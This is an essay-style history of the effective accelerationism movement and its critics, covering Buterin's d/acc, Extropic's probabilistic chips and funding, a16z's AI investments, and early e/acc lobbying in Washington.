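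Jezos had personal reasons for caring about states of mind. He said in the Space that he had become nihilistic while studying physics, and that talented friends had been "doomerpilled" by reading too much LessWrong. He said he had also heard of some who took their own lives. He wanted e/acc to be a cheerful culture that would pull such people out of despair. This was a humane aim, but a belief can be depressing and still be true.

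Calling someone a "decel" accuses them of wanting control. Jezos argued from Fisher's theorem that fast improvement needs variance, while anyone who wants control needs predictability. He concluded that slowing things down and seeking control were "the same goal". But people can want to slow down for other reasons, such as uncertainty about the dangers ahead.

Other speakers had their own explanations for the decels' views. Masad thought decels were typically rich and isolated from ordinary society, and that people without discipline in their own lives wanted a world government to supply it. bayeslord saw Protestant guilt in them. Andreessen mentioned Nietzsche's "slave morality" and the communist intellectual's hope of being in charge. When somebody eventually asked what policies the decels were proposing, bayeslord began with the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried. He mentioned licences for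 training models only after Masad asked about regulating chips.

bayeslord did have one worry that required no theory of his opponents' psychology. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom considered what would happen if some future invention let almost anyone destroy a city. He concluded that a civilization in that position might need extremely thorough surveillance and much stronger global government. bayeslord took this as a recommendation, although Bostrom presented it as one consideration to weigh against others. Still, it is reasonable to fear that a government would build such a system and misuse it, whatever the intentions of the people who first proposed it.

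"Doomer" and "decel" also lump together people who disagree with one another, as Andreessen's list of enemies did. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the training of more powerful models but welcomes most other technology. Gebru cares about the harm AI already does, and Raimondo wanted the United States to be cautious without falling behind China. Some supporters of degrowth doubt that superintelligence is coming.

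Treating these people as one camp leads to answering the wrong argument. The benefits of economic growth are a good reply to degrowth, but they don't answer Yudkowsky, who agrees about growth. Their remedies differ too. A law that made banks test mortgage algorithms for racial bias would do nothing to prevent extinction, and banks could keep using those algorithms even if work on larger models halted. An industry lobbyist can fairly group together everyone who supports a particular bill, though they may have nothing else in common.

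No one says how much risk a person must believe in to count as a doomer, either. Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he put the chance of a terrible outcome at 8% or 9%. He had lowered it from about 10% the year before, partly because AI seemed to have improved less between March 2023 and March 2024 than in the previous twelve months. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had a similar figure and called it almost "maximally inconvenient". Wiblin said the benefits of speed would clearly outweigh the risk at one in a thousand, and it would be crazy to carry on at one in two. Between 1% and 10% he could not tell. A choice between "doomer" and "accelerationist" is least informative in that range.

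### Newspapers, companies and the White House

The OpenAI crisis brought "doomer" to general readers. On 19 November 2023 The Economist divided the industry into "doomers" and "boomers". The second word did not catch on, perhaps because it already meant someone born soon after the Second World War.

OpenAI's board then appointed Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. People quickly found a post from September in which he said that if AI development was moving at a speed of 10, it should slow to 1 or 2. That made him a decel in the literal sense. He spent the next few days helping to negotiate Altman's return, and said he was pleased when it happened.

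More powerful people later used the word "doomer". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in a July 2025 interview that being called a doomer made him very angry, because his father had died of an illness that became much more treatable a few years later. In August, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives" had been wrong, since no single model had raced ahead of its competitors. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, complained in January 2026 that respected people had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative". Counting uses of the word would poorly measure how far the AI insult spread, because a search for "doomer" also finds articles about climate change and gloomy young men.

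Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic and a former technology journalist, tried to hold both positions. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared AI systems to creatures in a dark room. He wrote that many people would prefer them to be a pile of clothes on a chair, but that anyone who believes the creature is not real is "guaranteed to lose". He hoped people could tame it and live with it. Despite Clark's optimism, Sacks replied the next day by accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering to capture its regulators, which repeated Andreessen's story about bootleggers.

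### Insults aimed at e/acc

E/acc's opponents could be just as careless. Some called the movement a death cult or said its followers wanted humanity to die out. The charge has some basis in Jezos's post-humanism, but it is unfair to Andreessen, who wants a much larger human population, and to engineers who added the tag to their profiles because they disliked bureaucracy.

Each side also suspected the other of violence. In the March 2023 Space, bayeslord disavowed violence in response to people who had accused e/acc of leaning that way. Shortly before, Andreessen had brought up Ted Kaczynski, the anti-technology terrorist whose bombs killed three people. Andreessen, a young and well-known programmer during the last of those attacks, said he had not opened physical mail since. He said a person who literally believed the world was ending would do "anything".

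That does not follow, because someone who thinks a bombing would discredit the cause and fail to stop AI has good reason to refuse, however high the stakes. But Yudkowsky made the suspicion easier to spread later that month, when he wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. He meant that states should enforce an international agreement, not that individuals should act alone.

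Some safety advocates adopted the language of doom. "P(doom)", a half-joking term for a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, became a standard interview question, and the entrepreneur Liron Shapira started the podcast *Doom Debates* in 2024. Others wanted a name that described their aim. The Twitter account AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes took its name from a phrase that people had begun using because "AI safety" had come to include matters such as rude chatbots.

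### Buterin's alternative

Buterin published "My techno-optimism" on 27 November 2023, ten days after OpenAI's board fired Altman. Fortune (2023) described the 10,000-word essay as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. To explain his position, Buterin drew a boy on a road with a bear behind him. In the accelerationist version, the road leads straight to a sunny castle, so the boy should run. Buterin's version keeps the bear but adds a fork in the road, with one branch leading to a dark castle.

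He agreed with much of e/acc. He thought American drug regulators were far too slow, and that even a decade's delay in technology would do enormous harm. But he denied that a "techno-capital machine" had solved past problems by itself. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed a treaty, and solar panels became cheap after decades in which people worried about the climate and paid for research. He also thought AI differed from earlier inventions because it might become a new kind of mind, more capable than a human's.

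Buterin called his own programme d/acc, a name modelled on e/acc. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. He took much of the programme's content from effective altruism, the movement e/acc had set out to mock. "Differential" comes from effective altruist writing on "differential technology development", the idea that people should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

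| Kind of defence | Threat | Some of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War and broken supply chains | Satellite internet, local production, self-sufficient settlements on other planets |
| Biological | Natural and engineered pandemics | Cleaner indoor air, early detection, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Attacks where people easily agree who the attacker is | Secure chips, hardened operating systems, proofs of identity that reveal nothing else |
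| Information | Scams and falsehoods, where people may disagree about who the attacker is | Community Notes on X, prediction markets, scam warnings in cryptocurrency wallets |

Buterin's case for defence is partly political. He thinks free societies do best where conquest is hard, as in mountainous Switzerland, and worst on open ground such as the Eurasian steppe, where people have to submit to a strong protector. Good air filters and quick vaccines would likewise give governments less reason to order people to stay at home.

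Buterin (2025) argued in *d/acc* that every part of the programme is necessary. Without defence, it becomes a decentralized e/acc, in which catastrophe remains a constant danger. Without decentralization, the people in charge of safety may become the threat. Without acceleration, whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead. He conceded that slowing down sometimes works, as with limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, but he did not expect it to work for ever.

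Many opponents of central control hope instead for a balance of power among numerous AIs. Buterin doubts that it would be stable. If two systems each double in capability every year, the stronger one keeps the same proportional lead. But suppose that more capable systems also improve themselves at a faster rate. One simple formula for this is:

dx/dt = kx², which gives x(t) = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t)

Here x is a system's capability, x₀ its capability at the start, t the time and k a constant that sets the pace. Suppose k = 1 and two systems start at 1.1 and 1.0. At t = 0.5 they have reached about 2.4 and 2, a lead of 22%. At t = 0.9 they have reached 110 and 10, so the system that started 10% ahead is now 11 times as capable as the other.

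The formula soon gives an infinite result, which no real system could reach. It also assumes that the weaker side cannot copy the stronger. In practice, engineers change jobs, companies publish their methods, and weights leak, as LLaMA's did. Whether many AIs could keep one another in check depends on whether copying is faster than self-improvement.

### Where the sorting fails

Buterin calls a technology offensive if it makes it easier to do things to other people that they feel the need to respond to. He admits that some cases are unclear, and compares "defence" to "freedom", a word people find useful even though they argue about what it covers.

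The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen saw a deeper problem in separating defensive technologies from offensive ones. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, pointed out that many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive. He then considered a simple rule that a technology is offensive if its owner can use it to kill people in another country. He found that the rule fails for vaccines, because a government can kill people by withholding one. Most technologies are in some sense dual use. He found it clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, though this is also difficult, because people who spread false beliefs often sincerely think they are helping.

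Computer security has the same difficulty. A program that finds software flaws can help the owner fix them, or help an attacker who runs it first exploit them. bayeslord had offered an answer in the March 2023 Space. He argued that if companies keep powerful models to themselves, the rest of society stays weak, and a criminal who builds or steals such a model has a huge advantage. If everyone gets new capabilities as they appear, he said, defences improve along with attacks. This argument is close in spirit to d/acc, and it is plausible for software that a company can repair in a few days. It is much less plausible for biology, because nobody can update eight billion people's immune systems that quickly.

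Nielsen worried most about what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilization and that anyone could easily make if they knew how. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If they do, the only protection he sees is not to discover them, and Buterin's programme does not explain how people could avoid discovering them. Bostrom's vulnerable world involves the same danger, but Nielsen would try to keep the recipes undiscovered, whereas bayeslord feared that governments would respond with surveillance.

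### Who would pay for defence

Nielsen also asked how the market would have to change. Clean air in a building protects visitors who paid nothing for it, so companies supply too little of it, and appealing to engineers' values does not change those companies' incentives. Nielsen noted that the makers of the Covid vaccines kept almost none of the value they created, and thought the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

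The economist Eli Dourado, whom Buterin thanked for comments on the first essay, was more hopeful. In *The political economy of d/acc*, a talk at an Ethereum conference, Dourado (2024) said that economic history is full of public goods provided by private people, and that the same methods could reduce AI risks without central control. English lighthouses are the textbook case. Private owners ran many of them, but with some help from the state, since they relied on the Crown for the right to charge passing ships.

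Buterin has worked on one such method, quadratic funding. Donors give to projects they like, and a central fund adds money until each project's total equals:

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one person's donation. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000. If one person gives $100, it gets $100. The formula rewards breadth of support, which is a reasonable sign that something benefits many people. In practice the fund is limited, so it scales the payments down.

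Buterin acknowledges that this has often become a popularity contest, in which obscure but essential software gets nothing. He now prefers to ask jurors which of two projects contributed more to a third, because people answer large questions badly. In one well-known study, people offered roughly $80 whether it would save 2,000 birds or 200,000.

Other money came from investors. Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator whose co-founder Matt Clifford had helped lead Britain's AI safety summit, opened a "def/acc" programme. 80,000 Hours reported that the programme paid founders' living costs for twelve weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000.

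### How the two camps answered

Wiblin thought Buterin's essay might be the only thing that both Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had ever shared approvingly. He offered Buterin the cynical explanation that everyone liked the essay because it had not chosen a side. Buterin replied that people who want to build can choose what to build, as well as how fast. He would rather see e/acc's enthusiasts work on tools that people control closely, and eventually on brain-computer interfaces, than on independent machine minds.

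He also thought e/acc's message appealed to developers more than its opponents' did, because its supporters told developers they were already heroes, while safety advocates seemed to tell them to stop. He hoped that "build, but choose carefully" could compete with both messages.

Wiblin suspected that the quarrel over rogue AI reflected an underlying disagreement about authority. He thought people who fear governments and large companies most will reject any argument that seems to lead to central control of computing, so, unlike people who broadly trust authority, they have a motive to find the technical case for AI risk weak. He traced his own trust to growing up in well-governed Australia. Buterin replied that he came from Russia, and added that even someone who trusts her own government might not want a randomly chosen major government to rule the world.

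His polls fit this explanation. He asked people on three platforms whether they would rather see one body monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year lead or see it delayed by ten years for everyone. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. Nielsen objected that people who follow the founder of Ethereum are bound to dislike centralization. Nielsen is right that the polls are weak evidence about the general public, but they do suggest that many people who distrust central power would accept a slowdown if it applied to everybody.

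Safety advocates made the criticism that most impressed Buterin. They argued that air filters and better vaccines are worthwhile if powerful AI is fifty years away, but that it might be three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. In that case, speeding up good technologies would not be enough, and governments would also have to slow down bad ones. Buterin had not proposed a specific way to do this in 2023.

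In January 2025 he offered two. The first was legal liability for harm, which he would place mainly on users and on companies that offer AI as a service. He also suggested holding the owners of hacked equipment responsible for what an AI does with it, to give everyone a reason to improve security. He preferred liability to rules based on the cost of training, and cited DeepSeek v3, a strong Chinese model that cost only $6 million to train. That figure covers only the final training run, not earlier research, but his point holds because a fixed threshold can soon become outdated.

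The second was a way to pause, which he would support if liability proved too weak. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of which had no military ties. The signatures would work for all chips or for none, so no government could quietly exempt its own army. The aim was to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. A training run that took three months at full capacity would then take 2.5 to 25 years.

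In March 2023 bayeslord had called the chip supply the most fragile point in the project of acceleration. Buterin was now proposing to build an off switch into that supply. This would make him a decel as the founders used the word, although he still wanted most technology to go faster and regarded both measures as temporary.

Verdon nevertheless argued with Buterin in public on *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, an a16z crypto podcast from Andreessen's firm. In more than an hour and a half, they spent about 18 minutes on open source, open hardware and AI that people run on their own machines, and about eight on whether anyone should slow AI down. The show's summary presents d/acc as a call to accelerate "more carefully" and does not mention defence, Buterin's starting point. As with e/acc, people were adopting the d/acc name for their own purposes, and Buterin had already found some who described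 their focus as "OFFENSE".

### Allies without the label

Open-source developers shared e/acc's dislike of licences for training models, often for their own reasons. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in July 2023 that strict controls would concentrate power in a few companies and governments and could make society less safe. That October the Mozilla Foundation published a statement in favour of open AI whose signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The signatories argued that openness would make AI safer, because outside researchers can examine a model only if they have access to it.

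Supporting open models did not mean thinking the danger was low. Connor Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that released some of the first large language models anyone could download. He later became one of the best-known campaigners for halting the race to superintelligence.

Writers on progress had similar reservations. Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, calls himself a "solutionist", meaning someone who admits that problems are real and expects people to solve them if they work at it. Nielsen welcomed growth but disliked e/acc as a "totalizing" vision, one that applies a single principle to everything. He pointed out that people have often made progress by giving up a technology, such as asbestos or the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

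Others used the "/acc" suffix without the philosophy. In 2024 a group of European entrepreneurs began using "eu/acc" for a campaign to make it easier to start and run companies in Europe. They called for changes to company law, share options and paperwork, all of which a person could support without any opinion about superintelligence.

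## Venture capital and its stake in the argument

Investors could also take up the e/acc label without the philosophy, and many of them stood to gain or lose from how governments treated AI. When critics say that venture capital was behind e/acc, they may mean that investors praised it, bought shares in its founders' companies, or funded the movement itself. The praise and one investment are easy to document, but there is much less on record about funding for the movement.

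Andreessen, Tan and others endorsed e/acc in public, some of them with a tag on their profiles that The New Atlantis calls "a sign of solidarity". Verdon's company co-sponsored the "Keep AI Open" party and he ran the online shop, but neither sum is public. In August 2023 a16z began giving grants to independent developers of open-source AI without taking shares in return. The grants helped a cause e/acc cared about, but recipients did not have to share its views, so counting the grants as funding for the movement would be misleading. A private gift to e/acc could easily have gone unnoticed, since the movement had no accounts to publish.

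### Verdon's company

Verdon founded Extropic in 2022, the year e/acc began. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he says he quit his job in big tech, moved back in with his parents, sold his car and bought about $100,000 worth of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Part of the money came from NFTs, which are tradable digital certificates of ownership. *e/acc memelord Beff Jezos, doxxed*, Deana's newsletter item about the Forbes interview, says he "funded his AI startup with NFT profits" but gives no amount.

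On 4 December 2023, three days after Forbes published Verdon's name, Extropic (2023) announced that it had raised $14.1 million in a seed round, an early sale of shares in a new company. Kindred Ventures led the round. SiliconANGLE's *Extropic raises $14.1M to build ‘physics-based computing’ hardware for generative AI* (2023) gives the same amount and lists HOF Capital, OSS Capital and Valor Equity Partners among the other funds. Tan, Prucha and Masad invested as individuals, as did Balaji Srinivasan, a former a16z partner. Extropic did not name a16z itself, although its list of funds ends with "several others".

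Some people who endorsed e/acc therefore also owned part of its founder's company. The size of each person's investment is not public, and they had other reasons to invest, since Verdon and his colleagues had built quantum computing software and hardware at Google, Amazon and IBM. But Extropic linked its business to the movement, calling the fundraising a milestone in "wielding the techno-capital machine". BetaKit's *Founded by Alphabet alums, Canadian-led AI hardware startup Extropic* described the announcement as cryptic and light on technical detail.

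Extropic has since explained what it is building. Ordinary chips suppress the random jitter of electrons so that a 0 stays a 0. Extropic's chips use the jitter. Their basic part is the "pbit", a small circuit that keeps flipping between two states at random, with odds that depend on its neighbours. In the standard model of such a device, the probability that pbit i takes the value +1 rather than −1 is:

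P(sᵢ = +1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2Iᵢ)), where Iᵢ = hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ

Here hᵢ is the pbit's own bias, sⱼ is the current state of a neighbour, and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. If Iᵢ is 0, the pbit behaves like a fair coin. If Iᵢ is 1, it comes up +1 about 88% of the time. As the pbits update, some patterns appear more often than others. Engineers train the device by adjusting h and J until the common patterns resemble real data, such as images, and then read off a new pattern to generate a new image. A GPU can do the same job, but it uses energy to compute the random numbers and move them to and from memory.

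The thermodynamics behind this is much sounder than the version in e/acc's founding notes. Physicists have studied the underlying Ising model for a century, and in the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton, an AI researcher who now warns that AI could wipe out humanity, helped turn it into a machine that learns.

Extropic's *Inside X0 and XTR-0* (2025) presented the company's first hardware product, a platform for experiments with an early test chip. By the summer of 2026, Extropic had made dozens of these systems and shipped them to early users, according to its *From One to One Billion* (2026). The company had also finished designing Z1, a chip with about 269,000 pbits that should use less than one watt, and planned to give early customers access in 2027. It intends to build a cluster of a billion pbits, which would take about 3,700 of these chips. Extropic claims up to 10,000 times the energy efficiency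 of GPUs "for the right workloads", which do not include every kind of AI, and customers cannot yet check the claim on Z1. Four years after its founding, the company has not shown that it can compete with Nvidia.

Extropic's largest potential backer is now the US government. On 29 July 2026 the Commerce Department announced that the company could receive up to $75 million in research funding under the CHIPS and Science Act, more than five times its seed round. According to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*, the government would take a minority stake in return, and the department still has to approve a final award. Extropic (2026) describes its letter of intent as non-binding and says the money would help connect Z1 chips into clusters and pay for a version made at an American factory.

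In December 2023 Verdon told Fridman that he wanted "separation of AI and state", because an alliance between officials and large companies could become a cartel with absolute power over the public. In 2026 he said he was "proud to partner with the Trump Administration". A government that owns part of an AI company is not separate from it, although a grant to a small chip company is far from a cartel, and he could argue that it weakens Nvidia's market dominance. The offer came from the department whose previous secretary, Raimondo, had warned against e/acc.

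### What a16z owned

A16z invested far more in AI than Extropic ever raised. It backed both companies that gave their models away and companies that kept them secret.

| Company | a16z's investment | What the company did with its models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bought shares in 2023 | Kept its main models closed |
| Character.AI | Led a $150 million round, March 2023 | Ran chatbots on its own closed models |
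| Mistral AI | Led a €385 million round, December 2023 | Released some weights and sold access to other models |
| xAI | Joined a $6 billion round, May 2024 | Had released the weights of Grok-1 that March |
| Black Forest Labs | Led a $31 million seed round, August 2024 | Released weights for some of its image models |
| Safe Superintelligence | Joined a $1 billion round, September 2024 | Had released no product |

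The amounts are for whole rounds, and a16z paid only part of each. It also owned shares in many companies that built products on other people's models, including Masad's Replit. A start-up that can download a good model for free does not have to pay OpenAI for one, so open weights were worth money even to companies that never released any. Andreessen had sat on Meta's board since 2008, so he helped to oversee the company that owned LLaMA when he discussed the leak of its weights with Jezos and bayeslord.

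Proposals to license AI developers could have delayed these companies. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring anyone developing a sophisticated general-purpose model to get a licence from a new oversight body. Mistral released its first model that same month, about five months after it was founded. A six-month wait for a licence would have more than doubled that time, leaving the founders with salaries to pay and nothing to show investors. However, the senators gave GPT-4 as their example, and Mistral's first model was far smaller.

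Restrictions on open weights would have been harder to comply with, because a company could not meet them by paying a fee or waiting. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block a customer or switch the model off, but it cannot do any of this to copies of weights it has published. A law that made developers responsible for every later use, or required them to be able to shut down every copy, would in practice have stopped open releases. Mistral could have kept selling access to its models, but it would have lost the free downloads that brought it to developers' attention.

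The rule that Biden actually adopted barely touched this business. His executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A common estimate of the computing used in training is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, it learns from. Meta trained its largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. Even the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, needed about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Andreessen's companies had more to fear from the order's possible later effects, because it also told the Commerce Department to study the risks of open weights, and a fixed threshold covers more developers each year as training runs grow.

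### What a fixed cost does to a small company

A hypothetical example illustrates the economic case against such rules. Suppose a rule costs every AI developer $2 million for lawyers, tests and paperwork.

| | Start-up with a $14 million seed round | Company with a $10 billion research budget |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of compliance | $2 million | $2 million |
| Share of its money | 14% | 0.02% |

If the start-up spends $7 million a year, its $14 million lasts 24 months, but the $12 million left after compliance lasts less than 21. The founders have to look for new investors more than three months sooner, with less to show them, and may have to sell a larger part of the company to raise the same amount. Some founders would never start a company if they faced that compliance cost.

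This gives start-up investors a reason to oppose the rule, and it gives the public one too, since customers benefit from competition. But if the rule applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, compliance would add at most 2% to the cost, and a start-up with $14 million in the bank could not afford to train such a model even without the rule. The example therefore supports exempting small developers more than it supports having no rules.

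A16z invested in both large and small AI companies, so its interests were mixed. Altman, who asked the Senate for licences, ran OpenAI, which a16z partly owned. If licences had protected OpenAI from competitors, a16z would have gained on its OpenAI shares and lost on others. Suppose a fund has $200 million in small AI companies and $200 million in a large one. If a new rule lowers the value of the small companies by 10%, the fund loses $20 million on them, and the large company must gain 10% for the fund to break even.

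Outsiders cannot do this calculation for a16z, because the sizes of its stakes are not public. But a venture capital firm makes most of its money from shares it buys early and cheaply, and a16z led the rounds at Mistral, Character.AI and Black Forest Labs, whereas it was one of many investors in OpenAI and xAI. It probably had more to lose than to gain from rules that kept newcomers out. Andreessen's attacks on a "government-protected cartel" fit that interest, even though they were partly attacks on a company his firm had invested in. Google and Microsoft also competed with his firm for influence over AI, and he could attack them without harming a16z.

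### Philosophy as cover

Molly White, in Citation Needed, calls effective accelerationism and effective altruism "a thin philosophical veneer" on Silicon Valley's usual impulses. She finds it suspicious that these philosophies keep approving of whatever makes their followers rich, and asks where to find the billionaires who adopted one and decided their wealth was indefensible. She thinks Andreessen is nostalgic for a time when the public revered founders and he could make large profits with few obstacles. In her account, he was reacting to workers who had begun to organize, his firm's damaged reputation after its bets on cryptocurrency, and legislators who regretted their leniency toward technology companies.

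Her question about billionaires can be partly answered for effective altruists. Moskovitz and Tuna have pledged to give away most of their fortune, and White grants that some effective altruists donate a lot and live modestly. The question is harder to answer for e/acc, whose supporters want investors to keep investing and regulators to leave them alone. An investor can accept all of this without changing anything about his life, so nobody can judge his sincerity by what he gives up.

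Andreessen's defenders can point out that he did not invent his enthusiasm for technology or his dislike of obstacles to protect the AI investments he made in 2023, since he had already expressed these views in "Why Software Is Eating the World" (2011) and "It's Time to Build" (2020). But both essays appeared after he co-founded a16z in 2009, and they favoured the kind of company his firm invested in.

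For Verdon, the evidence from timing is mixed. He started his company and the movement in the same year, but he posted under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, and he told Fridman that he did so to have his ideas judged apart from his job and status. Readers who did not know that Jezos ran a company could not become its customers, so e/acc was a poor way to advertise it before December 2023, though some investors may have known privately who he was.

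The policies Verdon favored also suited his business. He told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. He expected customers to avoid unreliable products and independent auditors to appear without a law requiring them. He rejected a proposal by Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others that companies spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, calling the number arbitrary. He was not demanding complete freedom, since liability is a real burden, but it would fall on companies that offer AI to the public, and Extropic makes hardware. Verdon also warned that the world's supply of AI chips depended too heavily on Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML. The supply was indeed concentrated, and Verdon was selling an alternative.

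Commercial interest explains the support of investors and startup founders well, and that of engineers with share options to some extent. It does not explain well why people listened to Jezos and bayeslord at three in the morning in 2022, since most of them had nothing to gain from what two anonymous accounts said about entropy. The most likely explanation is that the movement's founders believed what they wrote, and that investors with money at stake, who could also have been sincere, found it useful and gave it a much larger audience.

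In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI built in an economy devoted to endless growth will pursue growth too, even when this harms people and the environment. Their main worry about e/acc is its "blind faith in markets" to guide technology. They would treat AI as a commons and limit the resources it consumes. They do not question anyone's sincerity, so a reply would have to defend markets rather than Andreessen's good intentions.

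### Money on the other side

Those who wanted to slow AI also had rich backers, some with ties to AI companies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, a year before Bankman-Fried did. If a16z's shares are a reason to doubt Andreessen's case against regulation, these ties are a reason to look carefully at arguments for rules that a well-funded company could easily meet. But a grant, unlike an investment, does not return money to the donor if the recipient succeeds. Most of Open Philanthropy's AI spending went to researchers, students and non-profit groups, in which it owned no stake.

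| Money | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's AI grants, running total | just over $370 million | Research, training and advocacy |
| All work on the worst AI risks, 2020 | about $50 million | Mostly salaries and research |
| FTX-led round in Anthropic, 2022 | $580 million | Shares in an AI company |
| Extropic's seed round, 2023 | $14.1 million | Shares in an AI hardware company |
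| New a16z funds, April 2024 | $7.2 billion | Shares in start-ups of many kinds |

Which side was richer depends on which rows one compares. The safety side spent far more on paying people to study AI risk and write about it. Open Philanthropy's grants came to about 26 times Extropic's seed round, and even that comparison overstates e/acc's funding, because investors gave Extropic the money to build chips, not to argue about policy. But a16z announced that it had raised $7.2 billion, more than 19 times the value of those grants. Only part of that money was for AI, and none of it was for e/acc, though it would help build the technology that safety advocates wanted to slow.

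E/acc could also manage with less money than AI safety advocates. In 2023 American companies needed no federal licence to train a model or publish its weights, and e/acc's followers wanted to keep it that way. Safety advocates wanted new laws and institutions, so they had to pay people to design them and win support for them.

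## From online camp to lobbying and party politics

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. The order gave e/acc's sympathizers a specific government policy to oppose, and the richest of them wrote to Biden about it within a week.

### The open-source letter

On 3 November a16z published a letter to Biden defending open-source AI, signed by Andreessen, Horowitz, LeCun, the game programmer John Carmack and others. They thought his executive order defined the models it covered too broadly and would burden small companies with reporting duties designed for large ones. The reporting threshold spared small companies, so the signatories had more at stake in the Commerce Department's study of open weights.

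Critics call AI models "black boxes" because nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches a particular answer. The signatories also told Biden that recent advances had solved this problem, and a16z told the British Parliament the same. Carmack and Martin Casado, an a16z partner, later admitted that the claim was false, and Carmack said he had not proofread the letter. The mistake was unfortunate because a main safety argument for open models is that outsiders can examine them. Outsiders who have the weights can run tests and find many faults, but they cannot tell from the weights alone what the model will do.

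The Commerce Department finished its study in July 2024 and recommended monitoring open-weight models without restricting them for the time being. This was the outcome the letter's signatories wanted, and it came from a department whose secretary had warned against e/acc. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed. The department received more than 300 public comments, other companies and many academics also defended open models, and the department's stated reason was that there was too little evidence of danger.

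### A promise to fund candidates

In *Politics and the Future*, Horowitz (2023) announced on 14 December that a16z would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who wanted to "choke off" important inventions. The firm had never funded candidates before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz to Back Pro-Tech Political Candidates* (2023). Horowitz called a16z's partners "non-partisan, one issue voters". He wanted the government to hold AI systems to existing law "without regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". FLOPs are the computing operations that Biden's order counted.

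Tech Policy Press interpreted techno-optimism as a political project to minimize taxes on venture capitalists' profits and regulation of their companies. Horowitz's statement does not mention tax, so in December the claim about taxes was a guess about motives. It became more plausible seven months later, when he and Andreessen listed a proposed tax on investors among their grievances.

AI was also only one of his three subjects, alongside cryptocurrency and biology, and crypto got most of the money. Before the 2024 election, a16z and its founders gave more than $40 million to Fairshake, a crypto super PAC. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Fairshake spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate's banking committee, and he lost his seat. Other members of Congress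 saw that they could lose their seats for opposing an industry, and AI investors soon tried to send them the same message.

Horowitz made the argument in Washington himself. In February 2024, he told Axios (2024) that parts of Biden's order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture".

### The Alliance for the Future

E/acc itself came closest to having a lobby in early 2024, when Brian Chau, a former machine learning engineer with a newsletter about AI, launched the Alliance for the Future in Washington. Verdon sat on its board with Jon Askonas, who taught politics at the Catholic University of America. According to Alliance for the Future's *About Us*, the chairman was Perry Metzger, an AI entrepreneur who had been active on the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s. One of the group's fellows had been a senior staffer in the House of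 Representatives.

The Alliance was a 501(c)(4), a type of American non-profit that may lobby without limit and need not publicly disclose its donors. Its founding manifesto includes an appeal for donations but no budget. It says that opponents had "billions of dollars in backing", which is plausible only if the figure includes the wealth of universities and donors as well as what they spent on the cause.

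In its manifesto, the Alliance for the Future asks governments to ban harmful acts and leave the technology alone. If someone uses email to commit fraud, the courts punish the fraudster and not the inventor of email. The Alliance therefore opposes new agencies and licences, and compares licensing AI to licensing statistics. Its approach works well when a court can punish the culprit and compensate the victim, but if someone releases an engineered virus, punishment comes too late to help and may not deter a person who expects to die.

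Chau kept his distance from the movement, telling an interviewer that e/acc had positions on "the meaning of life", whereas his organization was practical. The group's manifesto goes further, opening with Peter Thiel's warning against "the notion that technology has a momentum or will of its own". Verdon, who was now on the group's board, had co-written notes telling people to follow the will of the universe. Those notes would have been a poor opening for a lobbying group's manifesto, because people who believe progress is inevitable have little reason to hire a lobbyist.

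This distance did not protect the Alliance from criticism. *Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks*, an investigation by the newsletter Transformer, quoted posts in which he called the United States a "Black Supremacist country" and described single women as "leftover". Chau did not respond to Transformer's questions. Transformer also linked the Alliance to Verdon's reported indifference to human extinction, the part of e/acc that a Washington group would least want to defend. The Alliance campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models. a16z (2024) also opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. The Alliance's website later still called the group "new", but listed Chau as a former executive director and named no successor.

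### Little Tech and Donald Trump

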